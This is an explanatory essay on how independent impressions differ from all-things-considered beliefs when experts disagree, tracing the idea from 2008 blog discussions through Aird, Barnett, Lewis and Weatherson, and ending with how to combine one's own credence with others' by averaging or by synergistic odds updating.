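# Independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs when experts disagree with you

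## The two beliefs and where the distinction came from

An independent impression is what a person concludes about a question from their own assessment of the evidence and arguments. An all-things-considered belief is what the same person concludes after also considering what other people think and how reliable they are. The two hardly differ on most everyday matters, but they diverge when someone has thought a question through and then finds that people who know more about it reached a different answer. Since 2008, some bloggers and researchers have argued that a person in this position should hold both beliefs separately and use them for different purposes.

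Suppose Ruth, a retired engineer, spends three weeks with the inspection records of an old bridge and concludes that there is a 70% chance it will have to close within ten years. She then learns that twelve bridge specialists have studied the same records and that eleven of them put the chance at about 10%. She doesn't know why they disagree with her, and when she checks her work she still gets 70%. But she would be rash to bet at those odds, because the eleven specialists are more likely to have noticed something she missed than the reverse. She might settle on, say, 25%, though people who agree that she should move disagree a good deal about how far. She would then have two estimates of the same probability, 70% from her own analysis and 25% after taking the specialists' views into account.

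### The terms

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Ruth's independent impression is 0.7 and her all-things-considered credence is 0.25, a gap of 0.45. A gap of zero can mean that everyone else agrees with her, or that she gives their opinions no weight.

Deference is moving one's belief or action towards someone else's because they hold it, and not because of their arguments. Ruth has deferred part of the way. Complete deference has an exact form, which the philosopher Adam Elga illustrates with a weather forecaster in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Given that the forecaster's probability for rain is 60%, Elga's own probability for rain is also 60%, and the same goes for any other figure and any other claim about the weather:

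P(rain | the forecaster's credence in rain is x) = x

Elga calls a person you treat this way an expert. In the weaker, everyday sense, an expert is someone whose training and experience make them more likely than most people to be right about a subject. Ruth can regard the bridge specialists as experts in the everyday sense without adopting their 10% outright.

An epistemic peer is someone you judge about as likely as you are to be right on a particular question. A peer on one question may be far ahead of you or far behind you on another. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) gives the example of Adam and Beatrice, who work best to different composers. Each is much better than the other at judging what helps their own work. Ruth may be the specialists' peer on the load a beam can carry but well behind them on how fast steel corrodes.

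People also defer for two different reasons, and only one of them involves all-things-considered belief. Ruth moved towards 10% because she thought the specialists knew better, which is epistemic deference. Now suppose the county hires her to plan bus routes, and the chief engineer tells the whole office to assume that the bridge will stay open. Ruth can draw up her timetable on that assumption without changing her credences. This is deference to authority, which means going along with a view because a job, a law or some other social arrangement calls for it. Large projects depend on it, since a hundred people will never agree on every design choice and somebody has to decide so that the rest can get on with the work. The two kinds of deference are easy to confuse in practice. A boss often knows more about what needs doing, and an assumption that an employee adopted for the sake of the work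 can become a belief without either of them noticing. One remedy is for Ruth to tell the chief engineer that she is following the plan but would have chosen another.

### What may go into an independent impression

In *Independent impressions*, the post that most people now link to for the term, Michael Aird (2021) allows an independent impression to draw on other people's reasons, as far as one knows them. It excludes only the fact that those people hold the beliefs they do, so "independent" doesn't mean thinking alone.

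Suppose one of the specialists telephones Ruth and explains that the worst corrosion readings date from before a repair that the records don't mention. If this convinces Ruth, her independent impression falls, perhaps to 0.3. It is still her own impression, because she can now give the argument herself and would have found it just as convincing in an unsigned note. If the specialist had said only that the bridge was fine, her independent impression would have stayed at 0.7, and only her all-things-considered credence could have changed.

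The distinction between independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs differs from the one forecasters draw between the inside view and the outside view. Forecasters take the inside view when they reason from the details of the case, and the outside view when they look up how often things of that kind happen. Either can inform an independent impression. If Ruth had ignored the corrosion readings and counted how many bridges of the same age and design closed within a decade, she would have taken the outside view, but the result would still have been her own assessment of evidence about bridges. And the 10% she defers to may have come from the specialists' detailed inside-view reasoning.

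Many writers use the terms loosely, though, with "inside view" meaning whatever a person thinks on their own and "outside view" meaning anything that corrects it. In AI safety research, "having an inside view" often means having a worked-out model from which one can argue to a conclusion without deferring to anyone. That is close to having an independent impression but more demanding, since an impression can be a hunch.

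Lewis uses the looser sense. In one of his examples, a mother plans to make easy money by betting that Google's share price will fall. Her child can warn her that research finds day traders seldom make much, that the hedge funds on the other side of the trade have better information, or that the whole family thinks it's a terrible idea. Lewis counts all of these as considerations of modesty. By Aird's definition, the research is evidence the mother should already have used in her independent impression, while the family's opinion can enter only her all-things-considered belief. The warning about hedge funds is harder to classify. It is a fact about the market that they have more data and faster computers, but this matters to her mainly because the share price already reflects what they believe.

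### From a blog comment to a set of norms

The people who first named the distinction were arguing for conformity. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, contributed to *Overcoming Bias*, which in 2008 was a group blog about errors in human judgement. In an earlier post, *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, he had said he would treat the average opinion of humanity as a better guide than his own judgement on most issues. In *Conformity Questions* (2008) he applied this view to the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which a volunteer had to judge the lengths of lines after a roomful of Asch's accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. This happened to each volunteer twelve times. A quarter of them never went along with the group, only 5% went along every time, and 32% of all the answers were wrong. Finney thought the volunteers had conformed too little, although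 textbooks usually present the experiment as a warning about conformity. He argued that when eight people flatly contradict one person's perceptions, the eight are usually right.

(Many of the volunteers who went along told interviewers afterwards that they had still believed their own eyes. So the answer they gave was neither an independent impression nor an all-things-considered belief. They were just saying what the room said.)

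Under that post, a reader named Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others". The concept seems to have begun with that comment, according to *Independent impression*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Finney took up the complaint the same day in *Naming Beliefs* (2008) and asked readers for suggestions.

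A man who had resolved to follow the majority had reason to want a word for what people think when they don't follow it, because a majority is only worth following if enough of its members have looked into the question for themselves. Finney's example was guessing how many beans are in a jar. If players call out their guesses one after another, the earlier guesses influence the later ones, and the average is less accurate than if everyone had written their guesses down first. Finney wrote that the beliefs Nelson wanted to name are arguably the more helpful ones to know, for majoritarians and for everyone else.

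Readers suggested many names, including "pre-social belief" and "hermit belief". Robin Hanson, the economist who ran the blog, suggested "independent belief" and "first impression". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, suggested "independent impression", "initial thought" and "uncorrected impression". Some liked "uncorrected" because it sounded humble. The argument for "independent" was that people who pool their beliefs should count shared information only once, so each person should contribute only the part of their belief that doesn't come from the others. Anna Salamon, later a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, seconded "independent impression", but the discussion ended without agreement.

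A year later Salamon and Steve Rayhawk gave the idea a stricter form in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice* (2009), on the forum LessWrong. They were looking for habits that would help accurate ideas spread through a community and contain inaccurate ones, even when nobody knows which are which, much as hand-washing helps stop the spread of diseases that people don't know they carry. They considered a rule that people should pass on only what they have checked themselves. That would stop a false idea from surviving just because many people repeat it, but it would also stop people from sharing almost everything they know. Nelson's distinction seemed to serve the same purpose with less loss. People could go on sharing what they had picked up from others, provided they distinguished it from their "individual impressions", which Salamon and Rayhawk limited to evidence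 that one has verified oneself.

This is much narrower than Aird's later definition. Read strictly, it would stop Ruth from using the inspection records at all, because someone else took the readings. In a comment, Hanson called the proposal the most promising concrete suggestion in the post, but asked where the cut-off should fall. He gave the example of something he has recently looked up in an encyclopedia and another person vaguely remembers looking up long ago, and asked whether that is an impression or a belief.

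For the next eight years hardly anybody used the distinction. Katja Grace, a researcher and blogger, revived it in 2017. In *impression track records* she proposed scoring people's impressions separately from their beliefs, because judging a question well and combining other people's judgements well may be different skills. She argued that the track record of a source's impressions is a better guide to how much weight the source deserves than the track record of its beliefs, which already include other people's judgements. Others seldom see those impressions, because people whose impression differs from their belief suspect the impression is wrong and prefer not to advertise it. When a reader asked what she meant by the two words, Grace gave the example of a friend's new project that seems stupid and bound to fail to her, but excites several other friends who work on similar projects. Her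 impression is that the project is unpromising, but her belief, which she defined as what she would bet on, is that it will probably do well.

Lewis reached an equivalent distinction in the same year by another route. His essay defends a strong form of deference, on which you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other single peer. He had to answer the objection that if everybody deferred, nobody would discover anything, and he did so by separating "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered". A researcher can then spend years building a case that the experts are wrong and still accept that they are more likely to be right. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who tries to reach conclusions about macroeconomics independently of the consensus but thinks that, if he became dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy instead of his own. Sumner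 adds that people have trouble with this because it implies "two levels of belief".

The advice then became simpler and more practical. Aaron Gertler's *Share Impressions Before Credences* (2018) put it as a rule for conversation. If two friends adjust to each other before they speak, each partly hears their own opinion coming back and moves less than they should, so they ought to state their impressions first. (Gertler keeps the word "credence" for the adjusted belief; in philosophy it covers any degree of belief, adjusted or not.)

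In 2021, Aird turned these ideas into a short set of personal norms, without claiming originality. Aird tries to keep track of independent impressions separately from all-things-considered beliefs, to feel comfortable reporting an impression even when people with more expertise disagree, and to make clear which of the two is being reported. Aird tries always to base decisions on the all-things-considered belief. Aird's example concerns existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Aird's impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia might well be more likely than extinction, and that it deserved more attention than it was getting. Few of the people who had thought hard about such risks seemed to agree. Aird therefore moved some way towards their view and used the adjusted belief to guide research and career choices, but still mentioned the original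 impression now and then, for fear that the community would otherwise become too uniform and overconfident.

### The standard proposal and what people dispute in it

The advice is to keep both beliefs, report the independent impression and label it as one, and act on the all-things-considered credence. At a public meeting about the bridge, Ruth would say that her own reading of the records points to a 70% chance of closure and that most specialists disagree. Her listeners can then weigh the specialists' views for themselves, because her figure doesn't already include them. When she decides whether to buy a house that would lose half its value if the bridge closed, she would use her all-things-considered credence of 25%.

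Some critics doubt that anyone has an independent impression, given how much of any person's judgement comes from other people. Among those who accept that Ruth has one, Lewis would give it very little weight against the specialists, while philosophers who defend "steadfast" views think she may sometimes keep believing her 70%. A listener who only wants the best available estimate may have no use for that number. One commenter on Aird's post argued that people should choose their research and careers by their independent impressions. Aird partly agreed, but replied that it would be very inefficient for everyone to form a well-informed impression of every topic relevant to that choice. It is also unclear whether a bad enough outcome could justify Ruth in acting on the 70% even though she believes the 25%, and whether a committee can deliberate honestly if its members argue from one belief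 and vote on another.

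## What an independent impression is

Ruth now thinks there is a 25% chance that the bridge will close. She no longer believes it is 70%, though she still gets that figure whenever she works through the inspection records. The EA Forum wiki defines an independent impression as a belief that someone forms without deferring to others. Taken literally, this definition would mean that Ruth has two incompatible beliefs about the bridge, so her impression must be some other state of mind.

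In *Six Roles for Inclination* (2024), the philosopher Zach Barnett calls an independent impression an "inclination" and identifies it mostly by ruling out the obvious candidates for what it could be. The argument depends on distinguishing core evidence (the evidence and arguments on the question itself) from testimonial evidence (what other people think the answer is).

### Ash's answer to the puzzle

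Ash belongs to a logic team whose members each work on the same puzzle and then vote on the solution. She gets the answer p. Then she peeks at Violet's answer sheet and sees not-p. Violet has the best record on the team, so Ash concludes that not-p is probably correct, but she still gets p when she does the puzzle. A team can have good reason to want each player's own answer, so suppose Ash's team wants a rule that tells her to vote for p. The rule has to pick out her impression, which is surprisingly hard to do.

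An independent impression needn't come first, so telling her to vote for whatever she was surest of at the start won't work. If she had seen Violet's sheet before she read the puzzle, she would have started out favouring not-p, but would still have got p when she did the work. Some of the names that Finney's readers proposed in 2008, such as "first impression" and "initial thought", are misleading for this reason.

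An independent impression is also different from a belief about what the core evidence supports. A logic puzzle supports the correct answer, whatever that is. Since Violet is probably right, Ash should think the puzzle probably supports not-p, even though she can't see how. Similarly, if the specialists have probably read the records better than Ruth has, the records probably support a figure nearer 10%. Ruth can believe this while still arriving at 70% when she reads them herself.

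Your independent impression can differ from what you would have believed if you hadn't known what anyone else thought, though most people would probably define it that way. In that situation, other things might have been different too. Suppose Ash always looks at her teammates' answers unless she is alone, and that when she is alone she panics and writes nothing. Her impression now is p, but if the puzzle had been her only evidence, she would have had no answer.

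Adding that she would have kept calm and reasoned perfectly doesn't help, because a perfect reasoner would reach whatever answer the puzzle supports, and Ash thinks that answer is probably not-p. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, compares the instruction to make your best attempt at multiplying 5 and 6 with the instruction to multiply them correctly. Someone who tries their best and gets 35 has followed only the first, and an impression is likewise the result of a best attempt, even if it is wrong.

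### Setting the testimony aside

Barnett concludes that an impression is a conditional judgement, one based on different evidence from what one actually has. People usually make such judgements by supposing something extra, as when they say that if Harris wins Ohio she will win the presidency. But they can also set evidence aside. A judge may tell jurors to ignore a video that the police obtained without a warrant. Each juror then has to decide what the rest of the evidence shows, even if the video left no doubt about who did it. To form an independent impression, one sets aside other people's opinions on the question. In the earlier *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett recommended this kind of "insulated" reasoning to philosophers as a way to hold views sincerely without believing them.

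Barnett makes this more precise with a theory he admits is crude, that to believe something is to be disposed to bet on it. A bet on Harris can be conditional on her winning Ohio, so that no money changes hands if she loses there. Ash's impression is then her disposition to accept a bet on p that takes effect only if she loses the evidence of Violet's answer. Her panic when alone doesn't matter, because her impression depends on which bet she would accept now. Similarly, Ruth would think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bridge closes, as long as the sale takes effect only if she loses the evidence of the specialists' opinions.

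For the price of the bet to match Ash's independent impression, "losing" the evidence has to mean that Violet's answer turns out to be worthless, perhaps because she guessed at random. If it meant that Ash will forget what Violet wrote, Ash should price the bet at her all-things-considered credence, because she knows the answer now and forgetting it later won't make p any more likely. Barnett grants that the idea of losing evidence is obscure and controversial, but philosophers already need it for other purposes, such as saying how strongly a fact that everyone already knows supports a theory. The natural method is to ask how much less probable the theory would be without that fact. Ruth can more simply ask herself what she would go back to thinking if the specialists turned out to have been looking at the records of a different bridge.

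When people set testimony aside, they must also set aside anything that rests on it. Barnett shows this with a case called Tautology, in which Ash and Violet consider whether p is a tautology. Ash draws up a truth-table, which lists every possible combination of true and false, and finds that p is true on every line. She remembers that "tautology" means a logical truth, so her answer is yes. Then she sees that Violet's answer is no. Ash is sure of her table but less sure of the word, and decides that "tautology" probably means a contradiction. Now she gets Violet's answer when she goes through the reasoning herself. But her independent impression is still that p is a tautology, because her only reason to doubt her memory of the word is Violet's disagreement, which she must set aside.

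In the companion case, Double-checking, Violet's answer prompts Ash to check her own work. She finds a mistake, starts over and gets not-p. This time her impression has changed. Violet's answer caused the change, but Ash could now defend not-p without mentioning Violet. Barnett's test is whether the testimony is an essential part of the justification, regardless of its causal role.

The two cases are easy to confuse in practice. Suppose Ruth hears about the specialists, decides that she must have misread the corrosion scale, recalculates and gets 20%. If she suspects the misreading only because the specialists disagree with her, her impression is still 70%, and the recalculation is an indirect way of deferring to them. If she checks the manual and finds that she did misread the scale, her impression is now 20%. But the test doesn't catch every influence. If she checks her work only when specialists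 disagree, and stops as soon as she reaches their figure, she will have a good reason for each correction but will never find any mistakes that moved her estimate closer to theirs.

You could make a judgement without any part of your evidence, such as everything you learned from Wikipedia or on a Tuesday. Barnett singles out impressions because they are useful and because people feel drawn to them. For example, you do a maths problem and get 3, but the answer key says 4. You check your work twice more and still get 3. You believe the answer is probably 4, but 3 still seems right.

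Impressions also explain how two people can still disagree after they have adopted the same credence. Ash and her friend Jet, who is equally good at logic, reach opposite answers about q. Both adjust for the disagreement and end up with a credence of ½, so they would now make the same bets. But Ash could still argue for q and Jet against it, and either would go back to their original answer on finding out that the other had guessed at random. If Ash reasoned correctly and Jet made a mistake, Barnett thinks that Jet's impression is irrational even though he no longer trusts it, because it disposes him to return to the wrong answer. Barnett uses the same point to answer Elga's worry that someone with 99 peers would have to treat their own careful thinking as a hundredth of the evidence. He replies that this thinking can still be done well or badly, even if it counts for very little in the final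 credence.

### Seemings, judgements and personal takes

The answer-key case suggests a simpler theory, that an impression is just the way things seem. According to Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism, if something seems true to you, you have at least some justification for believing it, unless you have reason to doubt it. James Pryor holds a similar view about perception. Weatherson (2009) describes it in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* as the view that we can trust our senses without first showing that they are reliable, unless we have reason to think they aren't.

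This would explain why Ruth has some reason to trust her 70%, and why the specialists' disagreement weakens that reason. But although impressions and seemings often go together, a person can have either one alone. Ruth calculated her 70% over three weeks, and she may have no feeling about the bridge that corresponds to it. She could also have a seeming that comes from other people. If all her friends have said for years that the bridge is dangerous, it may look dangerous to her before she opens the records.

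Schoenfield's *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015) uses the word "judgment" for something close to an impression. A pilot works out from the instruments that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns that the plane is high enough for hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and that pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get them right only half the time. Many people think the pilot's credence should fall to 0.5. But the pilot's judgment is still that there is enough fuel, because that is the likeliest answer on the first-order evidence alone. First-order evidence is everything except evidence about what it is rational to conclude.

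Schoenfield's judgement leaves out more than an independent impression does. Aird's definition excludes only other people's beliefs, and nobody in this story disagrees with the pilot about the fuel, so the pilot's independent impression should take the hypoxia into account and would be 0.5. Likewise, if Ruth knows that her past estimates have usually been too high, she should correct for this before she reports an impression. Schoenfield's judgement is also an answer with no degree of confidence attached, whereas Ruth's impression is a probability. Schoenfield explains this judgement partly as what you would believe if you had only the first-order evidence, which wouldn't work for someone who panics when alone.

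Alex Worsnip proposed the "personal take" in 2023 for voters who moderate their beliefs in response to disagreement when their opponents won't. Joshi, in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, describes it as a person's judgement about what their first-order evidence supported before the disagreement. If this means an opinion about what the evidence supports, it has the problem Ash's case revealed, since Ruth thinks the records probably support the specialists. It makes more sense as the answer the person gets from the evidence. Joshi also points out that a personal take can change when people respond to disagreement by looking for more evidence. Voters who read the other side's sources may end up with a more moderate take, much as Ash changed her impression by checking her work.

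A different approach, in Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, treats the situation as temporary. In one example, Claire and Mallory split a lunch bill. Claire calculates that they owe $25 each, and Mallory gets $27. Each thought the matter was settled until they compared answers. Now both are less confident and will redo the sum. Staffel calls attitudes held on the way to an answer "transitional", and those in which reasoning ends "terminal". This approach suits a lunch bill, which takes a minute to recalculate, but Ruth has already rechecked her work and has to settle on some belief about the bridge. She may go on having her impression for years afterwards.

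### One's own judgement as evidence

Ruth could also look at her impression as an outsider would. If a specialist's opinion is evidence about the bridge, so is the fact that a retired engineer studied the records for three weeks and came to 70%. A neighbour who hadn't seen the records would be right to take that seriously, but Ruth has already used them to reach 70%. If she then goes higher because a competent engineer, herself, came to that conclusion, she counts the same records twice.

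To avoid this, either the judgement or the evidence behind it has to drop out. Weatherson puts the choice in terms of "screening off", an idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. A fact C screens off B as evidence for A if

P(A | B) > P(A), but P(A | B and C) = P(A | C)

Fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence that a suspect is guilty because they show that the suspect was there. Once the detectives know the suspect was there, the fingerprints add nothing to the case for guilt. If judgements screen evidence in this way, the records have no further bearing on what Ruth should believe once she has reached her conclusion, and she knows only what the neighbour knows. If evidence screens judgements, her belief should rest on the records alone, and the fact that she drew a conclusion from them gives her no further evidence.

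Whether judgements screen evidence matters when somebody equally reliable disagrees with Ruth. If they do, she has one judgement on each side and no reason to prefer either. If they don't, she still has the records, which support whoever read them correctly. Weatherson therefore argues that the "equal weight" view, on which a peer's conclusion counts as much as one's own, depends on the claim that judgements screen evidence, which he thinks is false.

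There is a good argument that your judgement screens off the evidence behind it, though. Sliwa and Horowitz's *Respecting All The Evidence* describes an anaesthesiologist, Anton, who works out that his patient needs dose B. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting mind-altering mushrooms in Anton's frittata, and says that doctors who have eaten them choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were actually ordinary porcini, but Anton has no way to know that. If he could still use the medical evidence at full strength, he could reply that it clearly supports B, so the mushrooms can't have affected him, which would be absurd. If his judgement screens off the evidence, he can rely only on the fact that he chose B and is 60% reliable, so he should be 60% confident in B.

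But then the quality of Anton's reasoning makes no difference. His colleague Anna, with the same evidence and the same warning, wrongly concludes that the dose should be A. By the same rule, she should be 60% confident in A and counts as no less rational than Anton. Sliwa and Horowitz find it even less plausible that someone with an excellent record could be fully rational in believing a conclusion based on their first misreading of the evidence.

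Weatherson adds an argument from regress. If Ruth's judgement screens off the records, then whatever she concludes from the fact that she made that judgement should screen off the judgement, and so on until she has no evidence left. One might reply that a rational judgement is one that she would make again on learning that she had made it. Weatherson answers with a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. Whenever his credence that a team will win is x, it ought to be

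y = x + sin(2πx)/50

The formula corrects a credence of 0.75 to 0.73, but once he adopts 0.73, it corrects that to about 0.71. Only 0, ½ and 1 need no correction. So the proposed reply would require him to be either certain or completely undecided about every game, even when he knows that the home team is much stronger.

Weatherson's other counterexample is less convincing. Helen, a doctor twelve hours into her shift, thinks that a drug is probably right for a patient, but that it could do harm and that more tests would settle the matter. Doctors at that stage of a shift are usually too cautious. If her judgement were her only evidence, she ought to correct for this by becoming more confident and skipping the tests. Weatherson considers skipping them terrible medical practice. But a careful doctor might order the tests even when very confident, because the drug could do harm. Helen's decision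 to test therefore doesn't show what she should believe.

Sliwa and Horowitz want to take account of both the medical evidence and the warning about the mushrooms. Schoenfield interprets them as saying that Anton and Anna should each be 60% confident in the dose that the evidence actually supports. For Anna this is B, the dose she rejected, so she can't follow the advice without first discovering her mistake. Bradley notes that anyone who could tell which answer the evidence supports should simply believe it.

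The dispute is about Ruth. Her neighbour can ignore it, because he has only her judgement to go on. Whichever side is right, Ruth can't treat her impression as something she has learned about the bridge in addition to the records.

### Second-hand knowledge

Hanson objected to Salamon and Rayhawk's strict rule, saying that "we actually have a whole range of indirection". Ruth's knowledge of the bridge covers much of that range. She has seen the rust on one girder herself. For the others, she has an inspector's measurements and his verdict that their condition is "poor". Her figure for how fast steel corrodes in salt air comes from a handbook she last opened ten years ago. She also has a vague idea that bridges of this design age badly, but can't remember where she got it.

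This is less of a problem for the definitions that Aird and Barnett use, because they don't require first-hand knowledge. Ruth can keep the measurements and the handbook, and has to set aside only people's opinions about whether the bridge will close. But what counts as such an opinion is also a matter of degree. A thickness of 8 millimetres isn't one, the word "poor" is closer to one, and an estimate in the margin that the girders will last five more years almost answers her question. She can hardly set aside her vague idea about the design if she doesn't know that it was somebody's opinion.

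Barnett raises a case in which other people's opinions on the question should clearly count toward an independent impression. A historian believes, against most colleagues, that a historical figure held a certain view, partly because the figure's contemporaries thought so. Their opinions are testimony, but it would be bad history to ignore them, especially since some of these people may have talked to him. Barnett agrees that the opinions should count, and says only that more work is needed on cases like this.

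One solution is to set aside only the opinions you will count separately. The historian wants to compare their own reading with their colleagues' readings, so they should leave out their colleagues' opinions. They can keep the contemporaries' opinions, which are part of the evidence that all the historians are trying to interpret. Similarly, Ruth should leave out the verdict of the inspector who wrote "poor" only if he is also one of the twelve specialists. She would then have different impressions for different purposes, as you would expect if an impression is a judgement with some opinions removed.

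No such rule could remove everything that people have learned from experts. Ash knows what "tautology" means only because somebody taught her. Ruth learned from other engineers what metal fatigue is, which loads matter and when a bridge is unsafe. If she set all of this aside, she would have no impression of the bridge at all, like a neighbour who knows about it only from newspaper reports of what the specialists think. So the critics are right that nobody's impression is wholly independent of other people. Ruth's is independent only in the sense that nobody else's opinion about the bridge's future is among her reasons for it. It isn't statistically independent. If the whole profession learned the same faulty formula for corrosion, she and the specialists will make the same mistake, and any agreement between them will be weaker evidence than it seems.

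A more technical doubt concerns whether one can sort evidence into kinds at all. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, direct it at the division on which Schoenfield's "judgment" relies, between first-order evidence and evidence about what one's evidence supports. Suppose you see wood shavings on the floor of Roger's office and wonder whether he carves wood there (C). You aren't sure whether the shavings strongly support this (S), since he could have brought them in on his boots. If you learned that they do, you would become more confident that he carves there. But probability works the same way in both directions:

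P(C | S) > P(C) if and only if P(S | C) > P(S)

If you learn that Roger carves there, you should become more confident that the shavings were strong evidence. An ordinary fact about Roger is therefore also evidence about your evidence, and Hedden and Dorst argue that almost all facts are like this. Bradley accepts that the division is contestable but thinks it is harmless in simple cases, such as when someone adds up a restaurant bill and then hears a friend's answer.

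Hedden and Dorst suggest sorting the ways a fact supports a conclusion, rather than the facts themselves. This works well for impressions. The specialist's phone call about the unrecorded repair supported the same conclusion in two ways, through the repair itself and through the specialist's belief. Ruth can count only the first when she forms her impression.

### Impressions and understanding

Barnett has always thought that large trade deficits seem like a bad idea, since a country, like a household, should avoid falling into debt. But he believes they can be beneficial, because he understands that most economists think so and they have studied the question far more carefully. This belief may be true and justified, and may even count as knowledge, but he doesn't understand why it is true. When he thinks it through himself, he still gets the wrong answer. An economist who explained the reasoning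 might give him that understanding and would probably change his impression, while hearing again that economists agree would do neither. Barnett tentatively suggests that nobody can understand why something is true without an accurate impression of it. If so, and if the specialists are right about the bridge, Ruth can make her belief more accurate just by moving towards 10%, but she won't understand why the bridge will last while she still gets 70% from the records.

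Barnett also asks whether a good enough impression could amount to understanding without any belief. In Barnett's example, Ash correctly theorises that a species of cicada emerges every 13 years because its predators appear every 2, 3 or 4 years, and a cycle with a prime number of years seldom coincides with theirs. Violet then tells Ash that she has found a better explanation, without saying what it is, and Ash stops believing her own. The philosopher Alison Hills analyses understanding as a kind of know-how, which includes being able to explain why something is so, defend the explanation and refute alternatives. Ash could probably do all of this if she tried, though she might not think so, just as people who haven't cycled for years can be wrong about whether they still know how. It is debatable whether understanding consists in these abilities or they just tend to accompany it. Barnett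 also stipulates that Ash's impression is an ideal response to the evidence. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because someone who reached the same theory through numerology would not understand why the cicadas emerge every 13 years.

Barnett uses the link to understanding to answer a 2005 paper in which Huemer called critical thinking "epistemically irresponsible", because people who think for themselves are wrong more often than people who trust the right experts. Barnett agrees that deference is usually more accurate, but argues that teachers can encourage students to form their own impressions from the evidence and still tell them to base their final opinions mostly on what the experts believe. The students' impressions will often be wrong, but by forming them they learn to argue and to explain things without appealing to authority, and they get practice for the many questions on which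 they will have no expert to ask.

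## How one's own impression is combined with expert opinion

Ruth went from 70% to 25% once she had counted the specialists' opinions, but she could have stopped anywhere between 70% and 10%. The simplest way to pick a figure is to take a weighted average:

all-things-considered credence = w × own impression + (1 − w) × experts' credence

Here w is the weight, from 0 to 1, that Ruth gives her own impression. The gap between her two estimates is (1 − w) times the distance between her and the experts. Her 25% corresponds to a w of ¼. The eleven specialists who agree share the other three quarters, so she gives her own reading of the records as much weight as those of three or four specialists combined. Lewis thinks people in her position should give themselves far less weight.

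### The case for averaging

Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees, but they disagree about whether a particular tree is an oak. After each has heard all of the other's reasons, Adam's credence that it is an oak is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is still 0.4. Oliver knows only their credences and that they are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either of them, so his credence should be 0.6. Over ten thousand such disagreements, Lewis expects that Oliver would do better by splitting the difference each time than by leaning towards one of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so they should move to 0.6 too. Adam may feel that Beatrice doesn't see how telling the leaf shapes are, but she feels the same way about him, and neither is more likely to be right.

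Lewis adds that Oliver can profit from any difference that remains. He could pay Beatrice 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the tree is an oak, sell it to Adam for 75 cents, and keep 30 cents whatever the tree is. This argument is weaker because it shows only that Adam and Beatrice lose money as a pair if their credences differ, and any shared credence, including 0.8, would prevent that.

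Lewis answers the objection that Adam has seen the leaves and Oliver hasn't by arguing that Adam's 0.8 already sums up everything he thinks about the leaves. If Adam averages his credence with Beatrice's and then raises the result because the leaves look so much like an oak's, he counts the leaves twice.

Averaging works even better with more people. If their errors are independent and scattered evenly around the truth, the expected error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The average of ten guesses is about three times as accurate as a single guess, and the average of a hundred is ten times as accurate. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. If the glass makes a jar look smaller than it is, even a thousand guesses will be too low on average.

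If Ruth were the specialists' equal, her opinion would count as one in twelve (leaving out the specialist who disagrees with the other eleven) and her credence would be 15%. On Lewis's view, it should be lower still, because they know more about bridges than she does. He compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock. Once you have read the atomic clock, you learn practically nothing more about the time from the sundial.

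Lewis's rule of thumb is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. The rule applies even when you have a good argument, if the experts already know it. For example, 38 prominent American economists were about evenly divided when surveyed on whether minimum wages destroy jobs, even though they had all taken introductory economics, which seems to prove that they do. If your argument is new, you should try to predict what the experts would think after hearing it, allowing for your fondness for it, and then publish it to see whether they change their minds.

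It can be hard to tell who the experts are. In the early 1940s, most specialists in explosives would have denied that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was coming, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said that it was. You had to recognise that the question was about physics to know whom to believe. When Carl Shulman challenged Lewis to apply his method to hard cases, Lewis gave a credence of 0.1 to the existence of God, 0.005 to the resurrection of Jesus and one in a million to extrasensory perception. To get the first figure, he discounted the world's believers because they hadn't reached their belief independently, and philosophers of religion because religious people are more likely to enter that field. These adjustments seem sensible, but they are his own judgements. Lewis admits that the more such judgements a question requires, the less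 the method differs from thinking the question through oneself.

### Why averaging is not the general rule

An average of two credences always lies between them. But sometimes the right response to another person's opinion is to move beyond both.

Suppose a council asks Ruth and Tom whether a footbridge that neither has seen will close within ten years. One in seven footbridges of this type does, so they both start with odds of 1:6. Ruth inspects the deck, finds rust and raises her odds to 2:1, a probability of 67%. Tom inspects the foundations and raises his to 1:2, or 33%. Whatever Tom saw tripled his odds. If Ruth had seen it too, it should have tripled hers, from 2:1 to 6:1, or 86%. Tom's estimate should therefore make her more confident that the bridge will close, even though he thinks it probably won't. Averaging their two probabilities would instead lower hers to 50%.

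The general formula is

new odds = own odds × other person's odds ÷ shared starting odds

which here gives 2 × ½ ÷ ⅙ = 6. To use it, Ruth has to know where Tom started and trust him to have drawn the right conclusion from what he saw. Their evidence must also be independent, in the sense that if the bridge is going to close, her finding rust makes it no more or less likely that he will find cracks, and likewise if it isn't going to close. If they had both relied on the same survey of the deck, multiplying their odds would count the survey twice.

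In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) use "synergy" for cases in which a person's new credence should lie outside the range of the opinions that went into it. In one example, from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor works out the dose of a drug and is 97% confident in it, after allowing for the chance of a mistake. An equally good colleague independently works out the same dose and is 96% confident in it. The doctor should become more than 97% confident, because the colleague has confirmed the result, but averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%.

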